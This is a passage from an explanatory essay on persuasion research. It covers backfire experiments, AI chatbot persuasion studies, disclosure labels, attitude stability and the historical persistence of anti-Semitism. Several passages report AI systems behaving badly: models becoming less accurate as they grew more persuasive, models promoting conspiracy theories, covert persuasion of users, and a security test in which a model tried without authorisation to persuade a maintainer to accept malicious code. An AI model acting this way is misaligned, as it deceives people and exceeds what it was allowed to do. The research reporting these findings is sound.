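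But some families and communities resisted. Islamic primary schools opened in villages that had just gained a state primary school. Suharto's party lost votes in 1977, a decade before anyone educated in the new schools could vote, although the elections were not fully free. In 1982 a rule on school uniforms effectively banned the veil in state schools. Among children young enough for the ban to affect them, the increase in Islamic schooling from the building programme was about two thirds larger for girls than for boys.

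### Whether unwelcome arguments backfire

Many people believe that an argument can backfire even without a ban or penalty behind it, but the best-known evidence comes from a small study. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. According to *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016), conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. Graph Paper Diaries' *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”* notes that the participants were about 130 college students, a quarter of them conservative. The finding therefore depended on roughly 30 people, only some of whom saw the correction.

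Wood and Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They corrected false beliefs on 52 issues, including highly partisan ones where backfire seemed most likely, and no correction backfired. They told Poynter (2016) that people were especially willing to accept corrections that embarrassed the other side, but that most also moved at least part of the way towards facts that hurt their own.

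People can accept a fact without changing their opinion, so opinions need a separate test. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three experiments that showed people evidence for or against gun control, a higher minimum wage or the death penalty. The minimum wage results, from the study's *Errata*, show the change in opinion, in scale points, between the least and the most evidence on each side. Positive numbers mean more support for raising the wage.

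| View beforehand | Evidence for a higher wage | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 0.77 | −0.13 (could be chance) |
| Moderates | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Supporters | 0.35 | −0.48 |

Backlash would have produced a negative number for opponents in the first column or a positive one for supporters in the second. People who saw two pieces of evidence in favour of the death penalty ended up more supportive of it than people who saw two against, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. Opponents hardly responded to either kind of evidence, but they did not move against the evidence they saw.

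A minority could still react badly without this showing in the average. Guess and Coppock used a statistical model to estimate each person's response to evidence in favour of a policy. By their estimate, 93 percent moved towards the evidence, and the share was higher when they later repeated the calculation.

### Bans compared with arguments

A ban on a practice is harder to ignore than an unwelcome argument, such as evidence against the minimum wage. The ban takes away something people value, punishes those who continue and affects a whole community at once. Parents know what their children have lost, and they know other families who want to replace it.

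The experiments with corrections and policy evidence are therefore a better guide to the effects of communication alone than the American and French bans. They suggest that people who dislike a message usually move slightly towards it or not at all, which is a reason to doubt that opposition automatically protects people from persuasion.

But these experiments tested short messages about facts and policies, mostly measured responses immediately, and did not attack anyone's identity. Longer campaigns by a hostile power may have different effects. Nazi radio seems to have repelled listeners in some German cities, as Russian television did some pro-Western Ukrainians, although both broadcasters backed governments that also used violence. In Indonesia, the state's school-building programme was visible and lasted for years, which gave religious leaders time to raise money, open their own schools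 and teach the next generation. An experiment with a single message cannot detect that kind of obstacle.

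## Conversations with persuasive AI

Unlike the fixed corrections and policy arguments in the backfire experiments, a chatbot can respond to a reader's objections within a second and hold thousands of conversations at once. In experiments, conversations with AI now change political opinions more than advertisements do, and more than skilled people do in the same kind of conversation. There is much less evidence on whether these conversations change values, how long the changes last, and whether people outside paid studies would have them.

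### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the immediate effect. In the study, 19 large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, talked with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid.

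A conversation with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, moved opinion by about 9 points. A 200-word message from the same model moved it by 6.1 points, so about two thirds of the effect did not depend on conversation at all. The researchers also tested several ways of making the models more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
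| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same, with leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict the effect of a reply. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model rated highest. Training can matter more than a model's size. OpenAI trained two versions of GPT-4o differently after the initial stage, and they differed by 3.5 points despite being about the same size.

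Using personal information to tailor messages made them little more persuasive, despite widespread fears about the practice. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found little advantage over a single generic message. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, they found little benefit from conversation either.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and found that where training and prompting made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

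Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots talk with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

Newer models seem to be more persuasive. In 2025, a team that included Joshua Kalla, who had earlier studied human canvassers, found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than the advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

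False claims can be persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to talk with a model that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and people rated the model that promoted it as more informative. But a later correction reversed the false belief, and instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

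The appearance of evidence does seem necessary for persuasion. In the *Just the Facts* (2026) experiments, a chatbot that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories had a much weaker effect when it was told not to use evidence or reasoned counterargument. Only 5.7 percent of believers moved to the sceptical side of the scale, compared with 16.5 percent when the chatbot had no such restriction.

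### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had good reason to be persuasive. Across four experiments, 6,923 British participants had 18,978 typed conversations. A website paired each participant at random with an AI or a person and did not reveal which. In the first three experiments, the topic was one of ten policy positions, and a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

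The human persuaders included professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They also included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

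| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching consisted of about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their results improved so little that the change could be due to chance. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with people, depending on the group.

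The AI's main advantage was speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In one version of the experiment, the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' pace and length, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed matters because it lets a persuader make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinion moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. Participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

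The evidence that claims are the cause is good but not conclusive. Slowing the AI changed the length and timing of its messages as well as their content, and may have given participants more time to think of objections. In *Just the Facts*, a request for short replies cut the number of claims by about a third without detectably weakening the effect on conspiracy beliefs. This may be because the cut was smaller, or because someone who believes a conspiracy theory needs an answer to one particular piece of evidence rather than a long list of claims.

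The fourth experiment measured behaviour by recording how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. An AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years to persuade participants to donate. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Both results apply only to typed conversation between strangers, in which the canvassers could not use their voice or appearance.

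### How much remains after months

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people answered the same questions five to ten months after their conversation, most of them after about ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

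Two earlier studies used shorter follow-ups. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after one month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up five weeks after a chatbot argued to participants that unauthorised immigrants should qualify for lower fees at state colleges.

| Outcome | Immediate effect of AI | Time to follow-up | Share retained |
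|---|---|---|---|
| British policy opinions, GPT-4o | About 9 points | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Views on benefits for unauthorised immigrants | 0.36 on a five-point scale | 5 weeks | 57% |
| British policy opinions, newer models | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Donations to Save the Children | 21.3 pence | 4.5 months | None detectable |

The effects of AI persuasion do not seem to fade unusually fast. Chen and colleagues also showed some participants a three-minute video of a teacher making the case for immigrant students, and its effect shrank by almost the same proportion as the AI's.

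The fading also seems to slow down. If 60 percent of the remaining effect faded every month, about 1 percent would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The 14 percent that remained suggests that a small part of the change lasts longer than the rest. But this comparison is across different models and people, and the confidence interval for the retained share goes as low as 3 percent.

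A shift that lasts for months is probably real, since people who only wanted to please the researchers would have little reason to keep giving the same answers. But participants who returned for the follow-up may have differed from those who did not, and the researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance. They had also picked policy positions that debaters thought they could argue persuasively, so the effect might be smaller on other subjects.

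### Whether values move

These experiments measured attitudes to policies, candidates and charities, not values. The study by Teng and colleagues comes closer to measuring values, because the chatbot tried to change people's judgments of how immoral certain acts are.

Each of the 53 participants rated a set of scenarios from 1 to 9. They discussed four with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with another chatbot that kept the conversation away from morality. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above 5, and for a stricter view if the rating was below 5. Participants spoke aloud and received replies in text.

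| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (the same people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The chatbot's push towards leniency lowered ratings by 0.47 points relative to the neutral scenarios, both immediately and two weeks later. The effect therefore lasted, but by this measure it did not grow. Teng and colleagues write that it grew over the two weeks, but ratings of the neutral scenarios also fell in that time.

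The design has another weakness. People who give an extreme rating often give a less extreme one the next time, even if nothing happens in between. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so this tendency would look like persuasion. Ratings of the neutral scenarios started near the middle, so they are a poor check on it. The researchers report that further analyses ruled the problem out.

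The result is still fragile, though, because so few people took part. In a comparison that combined both directions of persuasion, the effect at two weeks was barely statistically significant, even after the researchers removed two outliers. They also infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but the evidence for this is indirect at best, since it rests on participants rating both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing.

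Other findings suggest that opinions move more easily than the commitments behind them. Argyle and colleagues found that persuasive AI moderated some people's policy views but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how much respect they were willing to grant their political opponents, which is closer to a value than a view on one policy. AI may also create doubt more easily than conviction. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but their confidence did not rise when the AI tried to strengthen their views.

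Actions are not a reliable sign of changed values either. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, how much a version of the conversation changed attitudes was not clearly related to how much it increased signing (correlations of 0.05 and 0.18). Versions that people said taught them more changed attitudes more, but did not produce more signatures. In the second study, conversations that focused on information about the issue were among the best of eight strategies at changing attitudes, but raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that combined all the others, including appeals to emotion and commitment, raised it by 23.7 points.

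An AI trained to get signatures would therefore learn different methods from one trained to change opinions, and neither would necessarily change people's values. No experiment has yet shown that a conversation with an AI changes someone's judgements across many subjects that the conversation didn't cover.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Participants in most of these studies had agreed to discuss an assigned subject with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla et al., 2026) studied something closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one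 openly persuasive conversation.

| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent change in a yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The openly persuasive conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. Kalla and co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into one.

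This is the best available evidence on everyday use, but the averages do not show why the covert effect was so small. The hidden arguments may have been weak, or people may rarely have mentioned the policy. If they rarely mentioned it, a chatbot promoting a broad value such as fairness or tradition could have more influence, because those values come up in conversations about work, family and money as well as politics. A 1-point effect could also matter in a close election if it reached everyone who uses a popular chatbot. The open conversation came at the end of the trial, so its effect probably had little time to fade.

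A model that isn't trying to persuade anyone may have no effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for one side moved people towards it. Ordinary informative conversations with the same models had no detectable effect, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had considered worth finding. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite two other studies in which everyday conversations with chatbots shifted political views.

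### Getting people to talk

A persuader who works openly must first find people willing to listen. Chen and colleagues divide political persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Laboratory studies usually measure only acceptance, because they pay people to take part. When the researchers simulated a real campaign, including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for standard methods. They nonetheless judged that chatbots posed no substantial threat at the time. It is harder for a campaign to find millions of people who want to discuss politics with a chatbot than to buy more television advertising.

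In the 2026 American elections, some campaigns used AI to hold text-message conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns gave the models approved material and instructions for engaging voters, sometimes to try to change their minds.

Few voters replied:

| Campaign or company | People or texts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Political, a company selling AI texting | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (about 1%) |
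| A group supporting a judge's election in Wisconsin | More than 1.1 million people | More than 10,000 (about 1%) |
| One campaign in the 2026 midterms | Not stated | 1.7% of the voters it contacted |

The Vector Political figures come from NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), and the Wisconsin figures come from Wisconsin Public Radio. A partner at Vector Political also told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. The lower figure may partly reflect voters who received several texts, or replies too short to count as a conversation. Either way, the company has an interest in reporting high numbers.

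In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites the 1.7 percent reply rate from CBS News and adds that only 10 to 20 percent of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters contacted. Even if everyone who replied moved by 13 points, as in the experiments with debaters, average support among all voters contacted would rise by only about 0.2 points. If 14 percent of that remained after ten months, the lasting change would be 0.03 points.

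Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90 percent of that, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about conversations with AI, because advertisements are not conversations, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and an effect of 0.2 points would not be visible in the results.

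His evidence on foreign influence is more relevant. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five, none of which rose above the second level of a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

These figures describe unsolicited messages from campaigns and strangers. An AI that people consult every day already has their attention. The covert trial suggests that it is hard to turn that attention into persuasion on a subject users seldom raise, but no campaign figures show what would happen if a familiar assistant raised the subject itself and argued openly.

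### Labels and warnings

Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to tell people when they are talking with an AI. In North Dakota and California, campaigns have to disclose this in their first message. In the week before the European rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) tested such a label on 1,500 British adults, who talked with a chatbot about a policy that a campaign was promoting. The researchers used issues on which people had proved fairly easy to persuade.

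| What participants saw | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The plain AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking with an AI. Even without the label, 98 to 99 percent of participants said so afterwards. Knowing what the chatbot was trying to do halved its effect. Participants who knew this also argued back more and thought worse of the campaign, though they didn't become noticeably angrier.

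A general warning may work about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They told some participants that developers or users can instruct a model to persuade, and that it may then present information selectively. They estimate that this warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent. Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no clear additional effect.

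The 48 percent figure may overstate the protection. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each combination of topic and method, then averaged the percentages. The average reduction was about 2 points, from an average change of about 8 points, which is closer to a quarter. But the average change is very uncertain, so the true proportion could be higher or lower than these figures.

Warnings seem to matter less for conspiracy beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, people who were told that the AI would try to persuade them still lowered their belief in the theory by about 9 points, and the warning did not detectably weaken the AI's effect. Orchinik and Rand had suggested that warnings might work differently in disputes about facts. Someone who knows an AI is arguing for one side has reason to suspect that it has left out good arguments for the other, but may still accept a specific piece of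 evidence against a conspiracy.

Knowing that a partner is an AI could even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked with an AI but some believed they were talking with a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and were more persuaded. The topics included everyday questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. On immigration, Chen and colleagues found no difference in persuasion between a chatbot that identified itself as an AI and one that claimed to be human, so any effect may be limited to topics people care less about.

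*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Disclosing a chatbot's purpose helps people inspect its reasons, but only if the operator is honest. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a security test in which a model tried, without authorisation, to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. No operator had planned that attempt, so nobody could have disclosed it in advance.

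Disclosure might also lead people to avoid the conversation, which would protect them more than scepticism during it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not measure this because they required everyone to complete at least two exchanges. They also caution that people may pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times.

### Repeated conversations over years

No trial has tested an AI openly and repeatedly trying to persuade people over years. The ten-month follow-up measured how much of the effect of brief conversations remained, and the covert trial lasted eight weeks and concerned one policy. The research is also recent. The UK AI Security Institute's team has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, but all within about two years.

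Repeated conversations could make a large difference. If a person talked with the same AI every week, each conversation could renew the effect of the last before it faded, and the AI could return to objections it had failed to answer. But the person might hear the best arguments in the first few conversations, learn to recognise the AI's methods, or stop using it. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the main questions for future research because the effect of a single conversation becomes so small.

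A trial of this kind would need to measure values across many areas of life, include people who stop talking to the AI, and continue for years after the persuasion ends. Single conversations may be a poor guide to the effects of longer persuasion. The gender equality classes in Haryana, which still had most of their effect two years later, took about 20 hours, whereas the conversations in the debater study lasted about 14 minutes.

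## How long changed values last and whether children inherit them

Ten months after people talked with an AI, most of the change in their opinions had disappeared. But a person may hold a value for life and pass it on to children, so a successful campaign could in principle affect people born long after it ended.

### Age and openness to change

According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, people change their attitudes easily in late adolescence and early adulthood, but this openness drops sharply soon afterwards and stays low for life. A rival hypothesis is that people gradually become more resistant to change as they age. Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, tested both using American election surveys from 1956 to 1980 that questioned the same people more than once.

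Survey answers also vary for trivial reasons, such as a misread question. If young people answered less carefully, they would look more changeable than they are. Krosnick and Alwin therefore used a statistical model that estimates the unreliability of the answers separately from real change. The results supported the impressionable-years hypothesis and contradicted the idea that people gradually become more resistant to change as they age.

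Young adults might still change more only because they have more new experiences, such as leaving home, starting work and meeting new people. *Opening "Openness to Change"* tested this using the Watergate scandal, which Americans of all ages learned about at the same time. The results again supported the hypothesis and suggest that young adults give more weight to new information, rather than just encountering more of it.

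These studies measured political attitudes. Other evidence fits the hypothesis less well. Some research finds that people become easier to persuade again in old age. Living under communism also influenced people well into adulthood, and Nazi rule had a lasting effect on Germans who were small children at the time. People may be most open to change in early adulthood, but experiences at other ages can also have lasting effects.

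### Whether adults change for good

An adult whose survey answer differs from the one they gave two years ago may have changed their mind, or may return to their old view by the next survey. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) compares two models of how people's answers change. In the active updating model, people revise their views in response to new information and keep the new views until something else changes them. In the settled dispositions model, people form lasting views early in life, and their answers vary around those views.

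Three interviews with the same person are enough to compare the models. Suppose that someone rates a policy 3 in the first interview and 5 in the second. If the person has updated their view, the best guess for the third interview is close to 5. If they have a settled view, the first two answers are equally good evidence of what it is, so the best guess is close to 4. The two models fit into one equation:

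predicted third answer = constant + strength × (w × second answer + (1 − w) × first answer)

A weight (w) near 1 indicates updating, and a weight of 0.5 indicates a settled view. Kiley and Vaisey estimated this weight for 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the General Social Survey, which interviewed Americans three times over four years. The results were complex but fit settled views somewhat better than updating. Most of the change they saw was temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was more common among younger people and on prominent public issues. A different method, applied to more than 500 questions from the same survey, gives stronger evidence that most answers reflect views formed before adulthood.

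Four years may be too short to see how adults change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that the evidence for stability comes from short surveys, while longer ones increasingly show that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* adds that researchers have debated whether people change when they should have asked how much. Even if most adults return to their old views after hearing a message, a new job or a new family may change them permanently, though these are much harder for a persuader to provide than messages.

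### How societies change when adults do not

A society's values can change even if no adult ever changes their mind, because younger cohorts replace older ones. As an invented example, suppose adult life lasts 60 years, every cohort is the same size, and 30 percent of existing adults support equal rights for some group, but 70 percent of each new cohort does. Each year a new cohort replaces one sixtieth of the adult population, so support rises by two thirds of a percentage point. It reaches 43 percent after 20 years and 70 percent after 60.

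Generational replacement is too slow to explain some real changes. Americans' average rating of gay people rose by 30 points on a 100-point scale between 1984 and 2016. In the invented population, just over half of all adults would be replaced in that time, so for replacement alone to explain the rise, the newcomers' ratings would have to average 56 points higher than those of the people they replaced. Many adults must therefore have changed their minds too. In East Germany, replacement accounted for only about a third of the early convergence with western views on state provision.

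Generational replacement also limits how long a temporary campaign can affect a population's values. A regime that controls schools for 12 years influences the people who are young at the time, and their share of the population shrinks as they die. The effect outlasts them only if they pass the changed values on.

### What parents pass on

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2012) found in *The intergenerational transmission of risk and trust attitudes* that parents pass on to their children their trust in others and their willingness to take risks, largely through upbringing. Some kinds of family pass on these attitudes more strongly than others, and the attitudes of people living nearby also influence children. People tend to marry partners with similar attitudes, which makes it easier for each parent to pass on their own.

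If parents were the only influence, a simple formula would show how long a difference between two groups of families lasts. Let b be the fraction of the difference that passes from parents to children:

share of the difference left after n generations = bⁿ

If b is 0.5, half of a difference between two sets of parents remains among their children, a quarter among their grandchildren and an eighth among their great-grandchildren. The table shows the result for several illustrative values of b. Nineteen generations is roughly the time from the Middle Ages to the 1920s.

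| Fraction passed on (b) | Left after 1 generation | After 3 generations | After 19 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 3% | Almost nothing |
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 0.0002% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 34% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 86% | 38% |

Parental teaching alone cannot preserve a difference in values for centuries unless children hold almost the same values as their parents. Yet some differences seem to have lasted that long.

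### Medieval pogroms and modern anti-Semitism

When the Black Death reached Germany, many people blamed Jews for poisoning the wells. Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, identified 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and in the early twentieth century. In 235 of them, residents attacked the Jews between 1348 and 1350. Nearly six centuries later, these towns were more anti-Semitic than the others on several measures:

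| Measure | Towns with a medieval pogrom | Towns without one |
|---|---|---|
| Violent attacks on Jews in the 1920s | 8.2% of towns | 1.1% of towns |
| Nazi vote in 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Letters to *Der Stürmer* per 10,000 people | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Jews deported, per 100 living there in 1933 | 35.6 | 24.2 |
| Synagogue damaged or destroyed in 1938 | 93.8% of towns | 79.1% of towns |

The figures in the first row come from only 20 towns, 19 of which had a medieval pogrom. Most towns with a pogrom had no attack in the 1920s. The link with the Nazi vote had also disappeared by 1933, when the party was attracting mass support for other reasons.

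The pattern seems to reflect anti-Semitism specifically. In 1922 a radical anti-Semitic party split from the nationalist DNVP, and the two had otherwise similar programmes. In the 1924 election, the DNVP's vote was 2.7 percentage points lower in towns that had a medieval pogrom, while the breakaway party generally did better there. The Communist vote was not clearly different, so these towns were not just more politically extreme in general.

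Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in large numbers until the seventeenth century, so hostility survived for generations among people who had rarely met a Jew. Local customs may have helped sustain it. Passion plays portrayed Jews as the killers of Christ, and churches displayed demeaning sculptures of them. Every year until 1968, the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated the 1337 massacre of its Jews.

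On an index that combines the modern measures, towns with a medieval pogrom scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than towns without one. Nobody knows how far apart the towns were in 1349. If the difference was one standard deviation, b, the share that survives each generation, must have averaged 0.94 over 19 generations. Even if the difference was three standard deviations, b must have averaged about 0.89. Parents alone probably did not pass on their views so faithfully.

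### Learning from the whole town

A model by the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier helps to explain how a difference between towns can last much longer than a difference between families. Parents try to pass on their own view and succeed with some probability, d. If they fail, the child copies someone chosen at random from the wider society, where a share q of people hold the parents' view. The chance that a child ends up with the parents' view is then:

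d + (1 − d) × q

Suppose that 20 percent of people in one town and 60 percent in another are hostile to outsiders, and that all parents have a 30 percent chance of passing their own attitude on to their children.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile people in the parents' generation | 20% | 60% |
| Hostile share among children of hostile parents | 44% | 72% |
| Hostile share among children of other parents | 14% | 42% |
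| Hostile people in the children's generation | 20% | 60% |

Within each town, the children of hostile parents are only 30 percentage points more likely to be hostile than other children, so b is 0.3 and differences between families fade quickly. But the 40-point gap between the towns does not shrink, because children who reject their parents' view usually adopt one that is common locally.

In the full model, parents also choose how hard to try to pass on their views. Those with a minority view try harder because their children are unlikely to pick it up elsewhere, and this helps minority views survive. German-American parents who sent their children to Sunday school after the ban on teaching in German behaved much as the model predicts.

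Newcomers can break this cycle by bringing different views. Voigtländer and Voth cite evidence that before 1820, about 2 percent of each generation in a typical town had moved there from elsewhere. Assuming 10 percent after that, they calculate that more than half of the people living in such a town in 1920 had direct ancestors there in 1350. If newcomers with average views arrived in the invented towns at these rates, slightly more than half of the original gap would remain.

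### Towns where the link disappeared

The link between medieval pogroms and modern anti-Semitism was much weaker in cities that grew quickly between 1750 and 1933, such as Essen and Düsseldorf. The model would predict this, because these cities grew mainly through migration.

The link was also essentially absent among members of the Hanseatic League, a network of northern trading cities, and it was weaker in southern cities that were open to trade. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that hostility to outsiders was costly in places that lived from long-distance trade, which gave parents a reason not to teach it. But the southern trading cities were no less anti-Semitic overall than other southern towns; their medieval history didn't predict which of them would be hostile. The link was no stronger in remote towns, although they probably had less contact with outsiders.

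Even where the link is strong, it doesn't show that a campaign can change a town for centuries. Towns that had a pogrom during the Black Death had about 1.5 times as many earlier attacks on Jews as other towns, so the pogroms were probably a sign of existing hostility rather than its source. Differences between towns can also last while the overall level of anti-Semitism changes greatly. After 1945, younger Germans became less anti-Semitic than their elders, although many had parents who had grown up under the Nazis.

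### Neighbouring places and misleading patterns

The economist Morgan Kelly doubts many findings of this kind because neighbouring places resemble each other. Ten nearby towns that share a dialect, a church and a newspaper don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence. Kelly explains in *The standard errors of persistence* (2019) that a study treating them as independent can find a strong link between past and present where none exists.

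Conley and Kelly (2024) show how serious this can be in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, using a simulation of 250 towns. They gave each town a historical characteristic and a modern one. Each characteristic tended to be similar in neighbouring towns, but the two were unrelated. A standard test that ignored the similarity between neighbours found a significant link 38 percent of the time, when it should have found one about 5 percent of the time.

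In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied basic checks for regional patterns to 25 well-known studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. Conley and Kelly later re-examined 30 studies with a method that adjusts for regional patterns and allows for similarity between neighbouring places. The results of only two studies remained statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

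The study linking medieval pogroms to the Nazi vote did better than most in Conley and Kelly's tests but did not pass. In the original analysis, a link that strong would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time if there were no real connection. Adjusting for simple regional trends did not change this figure, but Conley and Kelly's main method raised it to 7 percent, and a more conservative test raised it to 32 percent. They did not test the study's other measures, such as attacks in the 1920s. They stress that a failed test does not prove there is no effect, and they think the available data are not enough to determine how much history matters.

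Voigtländer and Voth had partly anticipated the objection by comparing each town with the nearest towns that had a different medieval history, typically about 20 miles away. Attacks in the 1920s were still 8 percentage points more common in towns with a medieval pogrom. For example, Königheim and Wertheim are just over six miles apart. Wertheim had a medieval pogrom and gave the Nazis 8.1 percent of its vote in 1928, while Königheim had none and gave them 1.6 percent. Comparing neighbours accounts well for broad regional differences, but the towns still provide less evidence than the same number of independent towns would.

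Voth (2020) surveys the debate in *Persistence*. He accepts that many studies misattribute effects or report only the analyses that worked, but he questions the critics' methods and concludes that persistence is real. He thinks researchers should now study how it works and when it breaks down. Voth co-authored the pogrom study, so he is not a neutral judge, but the towns where the link disappeared are useful evidence about when persistence breaks down.

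Kelly's objection applies to comparisons between places, so it does little to weaken the main evidence on birth cohorts in Germany. It matters more for the finding that Nazi schooling had the largest effect in towns with an anti-Semitic past. It also adds to doubts about whether Nazi radio backfired in towns without a medieval massacre.

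## When mass persuasion lasts, fades or backfires

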